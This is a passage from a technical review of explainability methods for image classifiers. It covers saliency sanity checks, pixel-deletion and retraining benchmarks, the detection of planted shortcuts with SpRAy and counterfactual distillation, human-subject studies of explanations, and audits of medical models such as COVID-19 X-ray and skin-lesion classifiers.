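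Guided Backpropagation failed this check but came first in the benchmark with the quarters, possibly because the intact quarter has a regular texture and the shuffled ones have noise. A method that mostly reflects the image could favour the intact quarter regardless of what the network has learned. Running Guided Backpropagation on the same pictures with a network that has random weights would show whether this is so.

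The check has since become one score among several. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, applied it to networks that assign a map of annual temperature to its decade. Their data came from 40 runs of one climate model, each with a map for every year from 1920 to 2080. They scored saliency methods on five properties, always in comparison with a random map:

- *Robustness*: small changes to the input leave the map much the same.
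- *Faithfulness*: changing the cells that the map marks as important changes the output.
- *Randomisation*: the map changes when the weights are scrambled.
- *Complexity*: the map concentrates on few cells.
- *Localisation*: the map highlights a region chosen in advance.

No method did well on every measure. Integrated gradients, layerwise relevance propagation and Input × Gradient were robust, faithful and concise but did poorly on randomisation. The gradient, and methods that average it over noisy copies of the input or the network, were about as robust and did better on randomisation, but were less faithful and less concise. Some scores also differed between a fully connected and a convolutional network.

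The poor randomisation scores do not come entirely from faults in the methods. Suppose a linear network has weights (1, −2) and the input is (3, 0.1). Input × Gradient gives (3, −0.2). With the weights scrambled to (−2, 1), it gives (−6, 0.1). The first pixel dominates both maps because its value is large, and scrambling the weights does not change that value. Maps from a method that multiplies by the input will always keep some resemblance of this kind, even when they show each pixel's contribution exactly.

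Bommer and colleagues deliberately chose properties over a known answer. They argue that the true explanation of a trained network can only be approximated, because nobody knows exactly how it processes its input. Results from the 360 temperature networks support this point. But five scores don't determine which of two conflicting maps to believe, and conflicts are common. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered disagreement between methods in their daily work. In an online part of that study about how people resolve such disagreement, 86% of the answers amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or to not knowing what to do.

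Some of these conflicts need no resolving, because the methods answer different questions, and an average of their maps would answer neither.

### Deleting pixels to score a map

Faithfulness scores are so common because they can be computed for any network. Usually, a researcher blanks an image's pixels one by one, starting with those the saliency map ranks highest, and records the network's output. A map scores higher if the output falls faster. Krell and colleagues used a variant of this test with 50 random cells.

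Even if the model behaves sensibly on blanked images, the score can mislead. For example, if a model returns the larger of two pixels and both are 1, blanking either one alone doesn't change the output. A map that credits both pixels equally then looks wrong, although it describes the model fairly.

The more serious problem is that a blanked image is off-distribution. The model in the previous section returns $x_1 + 100\,x_2(x_1 - x_2)$, and the two pixels of every real image are equal. For the image (1, 1) it returns 1. If a researcher blanks the first pixel, the output drops to −100, nearly all of it because of a term that is zero for every real image. Scattering thousands of black pixels over a photograph may cause similar behaviour in a large network, and a map can then score highly for finding the pixels whose removal most disrupts the network's output.

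Which method scores best can also depend on how the scoring is done. In a second test, Krell and colleagues replaced one cell at a time with each of five values, ranging from one standard deviation below the average to one above it. This avoids extreme values but still produces cells that clash with their neighbours. The gradient and Input × Gradient scored almost the same when the team compared the ranks of the cells, but differed substantially when the team compared the values themselves.

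In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They deleted the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trained a new network on what was left and measured its accuracy. Because the new network has learned from blanked images, they are no longer off-distribution for it. By this measure, gradient saliency, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than random choice at finding important pixels. Only certain methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image did better than random.

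Retraining takes a lot of computation, since each method and each share of deleted pixels requires new networks. It also means that the test measures the new networks instead of the original model. If the first pixel is blank in every image of the two-pixel world, the new network learns to use the second pixel and loses no accuracy. Under ROAR, the first pixel would then count as unimportant, even if the original model had used only that pixel.

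Filling the gaps with realistic content has much the same effect. A good generative model would infer the first pixel's old value from the second pixel and restore it, so the output would not change. The image would stay realistic, but the researcher would have removed nothing from it. Both remedies therefore measure the information in the images, as the matching version of Shapley values does.

### Finding a planted shortcut

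These tests all examine which parts of an image a map highlights, but someone auditing a medical model also needs to know whether the map would reveal a shortcut she doesn't suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted artefacts in training images, confirmed that the networks relied on them, and then applied saliency methods and two other kinds of explanation as a user unaware of the artefacts would. The methods did badly, above all when the artefact was something like a blurred background, which has no outline for a heat map to highlight. Saliency methods also sometimes highlighted the artefact in networks that did not rely on it.

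A more recent comparison adds detail on when heat maps succeed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used five collections of images, each with a shortcut:

- *Squares*: the label is the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- *Smile*: the label is whether a face smiles, and the shortcut is how opaque a watermark in the corner is.
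- *Blond*: the label is hair colour, and the shortcut is gender.
- *Tissue*: the label is whether a microscope image contains cancer, and the shortcut is the colour cast of the hospital's equipment.
- *Follicles*: the label is the stage of an ovarian follicle, and the shortcut is its size.

For all but the last, they selected 1,000 images in which the shortcut almost always fits. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class have the shortcut feature and 98% of the other lack it, leaving ten exceptions in each. In the asymmetric version, the feature is evenly split in one class and rare in the other. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on each collection.

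The networks were tested on the exceptions to confirm that they used the shortcuts. The measure, *average group accuracy*, is the mean of the accuracies for the four combinations of class and shortcut, so rare groups count as much as common ones. On symmetric Squares, the network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, which contained the same shortcut, but its average group accuracy on test images was 51.1%, so it had learned almost nothing but the background. The network for symmetric Blond reached 72.7%, so it relied only partly on gender.

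Delzer and Bender looked for the shortcuts with SpRAy, a method that computes a heat map for every image and groups similar heat maps into clusters. If a network judges some faces by the mouth and others by the watermark, the two kinds of heat map should form separate clusters. This worked almost perfectly on Squares. On symmetric Smile, SpRAy marked 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but the published accuracy implies that only six of them did. On Blond, it produced no usable clusters.

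Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so even the successes relied on clusters that the researchers drew by hand on plots of the data after trying many settings. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have repeated the results.

In two cases, however, the heat maps revealed features that nobody had planted. Some of the tissue images, all in the same class, had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar. In Blond, it grouped the faces by background colour. These features may be real shortcuts that arose by chance when the team selected the 1,000 images, and a researcher who tested only for gender would have missed them. Or SpRAy may have grouped the images merely because they look alike. A researcher could use probe images to decide, by pasting the black bar onto tissue images without one and seeing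 whether the output changes. Delzer and Bender left these features aside because they had no labels for them.

### Counterexamples against heat maps

A counterfactual image can reveal a shortcut more directly, because it shows what the network would accept as the other class. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with a four-step correction method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD).

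1. The smooth counterfactual explorer, the diffusion-based search from the section on counterfactual images, alters each training image until the network changes its answer.
2. A teacher, who may be a person or another network, looks at the result and judges whether the true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The network trains again on the enlarged collection.

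If the network relies on the watermark to detect smiles, the search will change its prediction for an unsmiling face to "smiling" by darkening the watermark. The teacher labels the altered image as unsmiling because the mouth hasn't changed. The image then goes back into the training data, which lacked unsmiling faces with bold watermarks.

Delzer and Bender compared this with four methods that need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both find the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC then removes it, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. Each method ran once with the true groups and once with the groups from SpRAy's heat maps. The table gives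 average group accuracy in percent and, of these four methods, shows only the best in each case.

| Task | No correction | Best of four, true groups | Best of four, groups from heat maps | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smile, symmetric | 51.3 | 68.7 | 64.6 | 79.6 |
| Smile, asymmetric | 59.4 | 80.5 | no usable groups | 86.6 |
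| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.5 | no usable groups | 79.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 78.6 | no usable groups | 87.2 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 81.3 | no usable groups | 78.7 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 77.5 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 78.3 | 83.9 |

Counterexamples did best on six of the nine tasks, and on four of these the heat maps gave no groups or much worse results. The clearest case is Blond, where gender shows in many parts of a face, so there was no single region for the heat maps to highlight consistently, while the search for counterexamples could alter the whole face.

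Heat maps did better than counterexamples on asymmetric Tissue. The counterexamples did not improve average accuracy, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, while all four methods that used the heat maps' groups improved the average a little. On symmetric Tissue, RR-ClArC with the true groups also beat the counterexamples, most clearly in the worst group, where its accuracy was 68.7% against 45.9%.

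Small differences in the table mean little. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with the groups from the heat maps and 79.6% with the true groups, even though the two sets of groups were almost identical. The team chose each method's settings on validation data with only two images in each rare group, so chance had a large effect on the choice.

The counterexamples also had an advantage that the table doesn't show. Their teacher was a network trained on a balanced collection without the shortcut, so it added information from images that the other methods never received. DFR had eight images per group in most tasks, and these weren't the fresh images its designers recommend. Bender and colleagues also tried other teachers on a version of Squares with a weaker shortcut. A person and a program given the true feature's location each improved the network, though less than the trained teacher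 did. With a teacher that answered at random, the network did no better than chance, so the benefit came from the teachers' judgements and not merely from having more images.

The search method matters just as much. Bender and colleagues got the following results on three of the tasks when they replaced their own search method with older ones.

| Search method | Squares | Smile | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
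| No correction | 51.1 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| ACE | 51.1 | 79.4 | 55.3 |
| DiME | 51.1 | 62.1 | 48.4 |
| FastDiME | 88.1 | 60.6 | 50.8 |
| Smooth counterfactual explorer | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

On Tissue, none of the older searches improved the network and two made it worse, so CFKD's success isn't evidence for counterfactual images in general. CFKD's gain is also smaller when the network starts from better features. With the counterexamples, the accuracy of the small network trained from scratch rose from 55.3% to 78.7%, while the accuracy of UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images, rose from 70.6% to 75.2% in one setting and from 67.9% to 70.6% in another.

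Delzer and Bender worked on both the 2025 paper and the 2026 study, so the later study is not an independent confirmation, despite its title. CFKD's scores on Follicles and the four symmetric tasks are the same in both to the first decimal, so they apparently come from the same runs. DFR's scores differ, falling from 71.9% in 2025 to 63.2% in 2026 on symmetric Tissue and rising from 73.3% to 82.7% on Follicles. These differences of about nine points for the same method and task are larger than many of the gaps between methods, and no group without a stake in any of the methods has repeated the comparison yet.

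### An agent that designs its own tests

SpRAy relies on a person to recognise the clusters, and CFKD relies on a teacher who knows the true class. Li and colleagues automated this interpretation in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). Their agent, a program built around a language model, proposes a feature that an image model might depend on, makes test images with and without it, and runs the model on them. It then checks whether its description of that dependence predicts the model's behaviour. If it doesn't, the agent reconsiders and runs more experiments.

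The team scored the agent on 130 models they had built to depend on chosen attributes from 18 categories, comparing its final description of each model with the attribute they had planted. The descriptions improved with further rounds of reflection, and the full agent did clearly better than versions that could not revise their first conclusion. A researcher works in the same way when they draw discs on a magnetogram and then change the frame because the first curve looks strange.

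The agent states its findings in words, so like DEXTER it is best suited to features that have a name. A general image generator is of little use to it for map inputs, but an agent could write a few lines of code to draw discs and vary their radius and strength. Testing the agent on a network trained on a known formula would show whether it draws the right conclusion.

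## Studies with human participants

People may learn nothing about a network from a picture, even if the picture describes it correctly. To measure what people learn, researchers show them pictures, ask them to predict how the network will respond to new images, and compare the predictions with its actual responses. If people who saw probe images predict better than people who saw something else, they learned more from the probe images.

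### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested images made by input optimisation. Each trial concerned one unit, meaning one feature map of InceptionV1, an early convolutional network for photographs. One side of the screen showed reference images that activate the unit strongly, and the other showed images that activate it least. In the middle were two new photographs from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. The participant had to pick the one that activates the unit more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

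The reference images were either synthetic (produced by an optimiser) or natural (photographs with extremely high or low activations). Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones, but were close to chance without references. They were also faster and more confident with natural references than with synthetic ones. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly in 72% of trials with synthetic references and 91% with natural ones. Participants who knew convolutional networks did not do significantly better than laypeople.

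People can therefore learn something about a unit from optimised images, but in this task they learned more from photographs. The photographs had an advantage because participants also had to judge photographs. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes and the natural references show dogs on lawns. Someone who wrongly concludes that the unit responds to grass will still pick the new photograph of a dog on a lawn. Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that explanations are mainly meant to explain a network's behaviour on natural images. That justifies the task as a test of prediction, but a correct choice doesn't show that the participant knows which feature caused the activation.

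### The effect of covering a patch

Supporters of optimised images claim that they isolate the cause of a unit's response, while photographs also show whatever usually appears beside it. A follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested this claim with two copies of the same photograph, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covering a different place. Of all possible positions for the square, the team used the one that left the unit's activation highest and the one that left it lowest. Participants chose the copy that they thought activated the unit more. If the unit responds to eyes, and the square covers the eyes in one copy and the grass in the other, a participant who thinks the unit responds to grass will choose the wrong copy.

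Five groups of 50 people took the test, each with a different kind of reference or none. Without references, participants were right in 60% of trials. With synthetic images they were right in about 67%, and the groups that saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch did equally well. Each person answered 18 questions, so the references added little more than one correct answer per person. Two simple rules that ignore the unit came close, with 63% each. One is to always choose the copy in which the main object is less covered, and the other is to always choose the copy whose square hides the more uniform area. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

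Natural references lost their lead in this task, as one would expect if that lead had come partly from general resemblance. But the effect of covering a patch is also harder to judge, and with every group scoring within a few points of the others, the study could have missed a real difference between the references. A fixed-size square may also hide only part of the relevant feature. The results don't support the claim that optimised images are better at revealing causes, though they don't rule out a small advantage.

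Both studies used InceptionV1. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave more than 1,900 people the task with two different photographs, covering 767 units in nine networks. Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time with natural reference images, and synthetic ones helped them less for every network. Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its synthetic images more useful, but natural images still worked far better. The newer networks were no easier to understand than InceptionV1.

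These networks all date from before 2025. The optimisation methods have improved since, but it is unknown whether the improvement helps people predict anything. The VITAL study and the DEXTER study by Carnemolla and colleagues collected people's judgements of the images but did not test whether people could predict an activation.

### Artificial animals with known features

Most users want to know what a network's final output depends on, rather than what a single unit inside it responds to. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can find this out from counterfactual images. They generated pictures of two kinds of animal, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. One pair of legs is moved inwards in Peeky and outwards in Stretchy. Within a narrow range of leg positions, both kinds are equally likely, so training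 encourages a network to use other features as well.

The team included two such features. Where the leg position was ambiguous, blue animals were more likely to be Peekies and red ones Stretchies, so colour added information. The shape of the blocks, from cubes to spheres, correlated with the leg position only where the legs already determined the class. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

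The classifier was an *invertible* network, in which every list of internal features corresponds to exactly one image. It turns an image $x$ into features $z = \varphi(x)$ and computes the score $w \cdot z + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. To make a counterfactual image, the team moved the features along the weights and ran the network backwards:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w).$$

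The score then rises by $\alpha\, w \cdot w$. For example, with weights (1, 2) and $\alpha = 0.4$, it rises by 0.4 × 5 = 2. The method needs no separate generator, which could introduce additional changes.

Each of 240 participants saw one of three displays with 50 images. The simplest was a grid of ordinary samples, sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. In the counterfactual display, each row showed one animal changing gradually as its score changed. The third display showed *concepts*, patterns that an algorithm had found in the network's internal activations, with the corresponding regions highlighted. Participants then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network, so guessing would again give 50% accuracy.

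| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The averages for counterfactuals and the sorted grid do not differ statistically significantly. Counterfactuals helped most with colour, which many people missed in the grid. Judging by their written answers, some missed it because they saw blue animals of both kinds and concluded that colour could not matter, as if a relevant feature had to fit every image. That mistake is less likely when a row shows one animal changing from blue to red as the score changes.

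Counterfactuals did worse on the background, which changed slightly along the rows. Of the participants who mentioned this change, 12 took it as a sign that the background was relevant and 9 thought it was too small to matter. The team measured the change with a separate network and found that the background had shifted by only 0.045 on average, compared with 0.66 for the leg position.

The correct answers in the table also depend on what "relevant" means. Sixt and colleagues determined them by changing one attribute at a time and recording the network's response. Changing the shape reversed 3.9% of the predictions, changing the background reversed 2.6%, and bending the animal reversed 3.6%. Changes in shape moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, whereas the other two changes raised or lowered it at random. A participant who called the background relevant was wrong by this standard,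 although the background decided the prediction for some images.

Along the counterfactual rows, by contrast, legs, colour and shape all change together, so nobody can tell from a row how much each contributes. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, since shape changed more than colour (0.62 against 0.44) but colour had the stronger and more consistent effect on the score. The team obtained its own answers from pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, but no group saw these pairs. The study therefore doesn't test probe images like those that solar researchers make by varying only the radius of two discs.

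Uneven exclusions may have favoured the counterfactuals. After reading the written answers, the team removed 48 people who had copied their text or seriously misunderstood the task: 9 of the 80 who saw the grid, 18 of the 80 who saw counterfactuals and 21 of the 80 who saw concepts. If the harder displays caused more misunderstandings, the people left in those groups were better than average at such tasks.

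All participants also received a list of attributes to judge. The 2022 test of unsuspected shortcuts by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues shows that the problem is much harder without such a list. Even with the list, participants struggled to find colour in the grid. In *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier trial of the same kind of pictures, only 43% of 30 participants noticed it.

### Ratings and understanding

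Asking people what they think of an explanation is easier than testing what they learned from it. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed gradient saliency maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from an ordinary network, one trained to resist adversarial examples, and one trained the same way but with an added layer that smooths its feature maps. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

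| Network | Enough information | Trust | Accuracy on clothing pictures | Accuracy on small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Trained against adversarial examples | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| With smoothing as well | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students trusted the ordinary network least, although the other two make about twice as many errors on unaltered images. Those two resist adversarial examples much better, which could be a good reason to trust them, but the students could not see this in the maps. The smoothed network's maps were also not much more faithful than the ordinary network's. In a pixel-deletion test, they scored 0.23 compared with 0.22 on the clothing pictures, and 0.24 compared with 0.20 on the photographs.

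The students' comments help explain the ratings. Students called the ordinary network's maps too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better. A map that follows the outline of a shoe looks right to someone who knows what a shoe is, but if the network responds to scattered pixels, the noisy map describes it better. A rating mostly reflects how well the map fits the viewer's idea of a good reason, which the viewer can judge without knowing anything about the network.

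In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured ratings and predictions in the same people. They used curves instead of images so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about the objects. Each curve contained a small peak or valley that determined its class, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map showed participants where to look. For some of the 200 participants, it marked exactly the stretch with the peak or valley, and for others the team shifted it so that it overlapped that stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice curves with feedback, everyone predicted the class of 20 more.

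Participants who saw perfect heat maps were right 69% of the time on average. Those who saw maps with 70% or 55% overlap were right 54% and 53% of the time, barely above chance. Yet 40% and 37% of these two groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who had perfect maps. Across all groups, none of the five ratings had a correlation with accuracy above 0.24. With perfect maps, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, so the ratings were most informative when the explanation was already known to be correct.

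Prediction is also an incomplete measure of understanding. Of the 23 people who saw perfect maps and predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, only 12 could name the peaks and valleys as the deciding feature. The other 11 may have learned to use the maps without grasping the rule, or may have lacked the words for it. The team also didn't use a real network in this experiment, because it needed a classifier whose rule it knew exactly.

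People's preference for a display can likewise be a poor guide to its usefulness. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 participants several ways to explore explanations of a bird classifier. In one of them, people could choose between two versions of each of six bird parts and watch the explanation and the prediction change. This allowed 64 possible birds, and half of the participants found it overwhelming. They preferred labels that appeared when they pointed at a part of the picture.

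In 61 of 72 sessions, participants used the editor as an experimenter would, changing one part at a time and restoring it before trying the next. Six people used the editor to correct their misreading of an explanation. Changing single parts is a reasonable start, but it can miss effects that depend on a combination, as with a model that returns the larger of two pixels. The explanations were the researchers' mock-ups, so the study shows how people explore and what they like, but it can't show whether they learned to predict a real model.

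### Counterfactual images against saliency maps

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare counterfactual images with saliency maps on an objective task. Baer and colleagues name counterfactuals as a subject for future work. The concept display of Sixt and colleagues highlights regions, as a saliency map does, but its poor result doesn't necessarily apply to Grad-CAM or integrated gradients.

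*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an objective test of saliency maps in which 1,150 people learned from a few examples how a classifier behaves and then predicted its output for new images. One group saw heat maps of whatever catches the eye in an image, computed without the classifier, and predicted worse than people who saw no heat map. In the study of artificial animals, the people who saw highlighted concepts scored well below 50%, so that display also misled people.

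Researchers could use the artificial animals to compare these explanations directly. They could train a network on the animals, randomly assign participants to see saliency maps, counterfactual rows, pairs that differ in one attribute, or the sorted grid, and ask everyone to predict its output for new animals. The new animals should include combinations that were rare in training, such as a clear Peeky in the colour typical of Stretchies. Otherwise participants could answer correctly by recognising the animal, without having learned anything about the network.

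### Who took part and what they saw

The study by Borowski and colleagues and the 2021 follow-up tested a small selection of units in one network, and both used photographs with extreme activations to make the task as easy as possible. The 2023 study drew units at random from nine networks, but accuracy fell sharply when the photographs to be judged had less extreme activations. An accuracy of 92% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect with ordinary images. Sixt and colleagues tested only one classifier on one set of planted features.

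Most participants were laypeople recruited online, and none of them saw a map input. Experts had no clear advantage in judging photographs, probably because everyone knows what dogs and lawns look like, but they may have one with magnetograms. A layperson would see a highlighted boundary near the edge of the Sun as only a line, but a solar physicist may recognise it as a measurement error, as happened in the study that trained on two solar cycles.

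## Audits of models built for real tasks

An image model bought by a hospital has no deliberately planted feature, so auditors have no known answer to compare an explanation with. They can still check a finding against real images, for instance by measuring the suspected feature in unaltered photographs and testing whether the model's output varies with it. Published audits differ greatly in how much of this checking they do.

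### Predicting performance on another scanner

Medical classifiers often do worse on images from a scanner that was absent from their training data. Testing this directly requires labelled images from the new scanner, which a hospital may not have. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) examined whether edited images can replace them.

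In one study, researchers trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection of over 160,000 images, and to grade breast density in mammograms from a collection called EMBED. They trained each chest X-ray classifier only on images from one type of scanner (Philips or IDC) or from patients of one recorded sex. They then edited the test images to look as if they came from the other scanner or from a patient of the other sex, and measured how much the classifier's performance changed. They compared this change with the change in performance on real images from the other group.

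The editor is a generative model built on an assumed *causal graph*, a diagram of what influences what. For chest X-rays, the graph has arrows from scanner type and recorded sex to the image, but none between scanner and sex. For mammograms, it has only the arrow from scanner type to the image. The editor follows the same steps on an X-ray as the face editor of Rasal and colleagues, changing the scanner label and keeping the code for everything else, such as the patient's anatomy.

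The score for chest X-rays was average precision, which is high when the images with the highest outputs show pneumonia. A classifier that ranks images at random has an average precision about equal to the share of images that show pneumonia. That share was 2.0% in the test images from one scanner and 6.1% in those from the other, so an unmatched comparison would have shown a difference even if the classifier ranked images at random. Stammel and colleagues therefore selected real images so that the groups from the two scanners matched in pneumonia status and age.

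For comparison, they also applied simple changes to the original test images, such as increasing the brightness, contrast or sharpness, or adding blur. The table shows how well each kind of test tracked the real change in performance. The correlation is 1 if the predicted and real changes lie exactly on a rising straight line. The rank agreement, Kendall's $\tau$, is the number of pairs of results that the test puts in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

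| Change of group | Edited images: correlation | Edited images: rank agreement | Best simple change: correlation | Best simple change: rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | 0.70 | about 0.47 | at most 0.36 |
| Both at once, chest X-ray | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Scanner, mammogram | 0.69 | 0.53 | lower | lower |

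Edited images were generally much better than simple changes at predicting how classifiers' performance would shift on new images. Real performance fell on Philips images and rose on IDC images. The edited images predicted the right direction for every classifier, but the simple changes missed the rise. On Philips images, the edited images misjudged the change in average precision by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 to 0.045 for the simple changes. On IDC images, their error was 0.032, no better than the 0.031 for a plain blur.

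The high correlation for scanners doesn't mean that the test can pick the best classifier. The experiment had 18 classifiers, nine for each direction of the move, or 153 pairs. If all nine in one group got worse on Philips and all nine in the other improved on IDC, a test that gets only these directions right correctly orders the 81 pairs with one classifier from each group. That alone gives a rank agreement of 81/153 = 0.53, slightly more than the 0.49 observed. So among classifiers facing the same scanner, the edited images apparently ordered as many pairs wrongly as correctly. The result for recorded sex is better. Its rank agreement of 0.70 requires at least 49 of the 72 pairs within the two groups to be in the right order.

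In mammograms, the edited images gave the right direction of change in 96% of cases but underestimated the size of the drop, most of all for an older scanner, the Senograph 2000D. The average error there was 0.031, compared with 0.033 for the best simple change.

Stammel and colleagues state that their method assumes that the causal graph is correct and that the data can determine the counterfactuals. The second assumption is rarely safe for individual scans, as the section on theory explained, but they compare performance on whole groups, which can succeed without it. The graph is a bigger concern because it has no arrow between scanner and disease, although pneumonia was three times as common with one scanner as with the other. The editor was trained on images without disease labels, so it could learn faint signs of pneumonia as part of how images from the first scanner look. The agreement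 with real images suggests that any such effect was small here, but it could be larger at a hospital that sends its sickest patients to one scanner.

The editor also needs training images from the target scanner. The method saves the work of labelling those images for each disease, but it can't predict how a classifier will perform on a scanner with no available images.

### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

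Earlier audits mostly tested which features a model uses, and the models they examined are no longer current. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied a kind of classifier that many teams had built in the first months of the pandemic, typically with all the COVID-19 images from one source and all the other images from another. They reproduced this setup with 408 COVID-19 X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly.

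The classifiers did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Neither the complexity of the networks nor positive images without visible signs of COVID-19 explained the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did classifiers tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

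Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a generative model to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

This generative model learned the differences between the two collections without using the classifier, so its changes show which shortcuts were available, not which ones the classifier used. The altered images reversed the classifier's predictions, but lungs, markers and borders changed together, so the reversal doesn't show which of them was responsible.

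The team swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray by hand and found that a marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect. They also moved the collarbones to the top border of the image, imitating a difference in how the patients were positioned, and the predicted odds rose again. These crude edits leave visible seams, but the control makes it unlikely that the seams caused the effect of the markers.

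A test on images from other hospitals would not have found every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both the American and the Spanish data, and the difference in positioning also appeared in both, so a classifier that relied on such features could still pass the external test. From this, DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease. That conclusion is partly an inference, because they measured the loss of half the performance but not how much the transferable shortcuts contributed.

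*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study, describes a way to check data for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. It uses networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell the positive images in a collection from the negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The study found such shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, had also supplied the Spanish COVID-19 images in the 2020 audit, where classifiers trained on Spanish data transferred just as poorly. The results need not conflict, because the audit paired those images with negative X-rays from a different collection, and because a search for blur or contrast can't find a marker in the image.

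### Skin-lesion classifiers and two dermatologists

The features of a skin lesion are harder to name and swap than a marker, because they often overlap and only specialists have words for many of them. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore had two dermatologists describe the edited images. A journal published the work at the end of 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

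The team examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were academic models, two came from smartphone apps, and one was modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition. For each photograph, a generative model produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other rather than with the original, so any flaw the generator adds to every image would appear in both. They worked independently, did not know which version was which, and could describe any difference they noticed in their own words.

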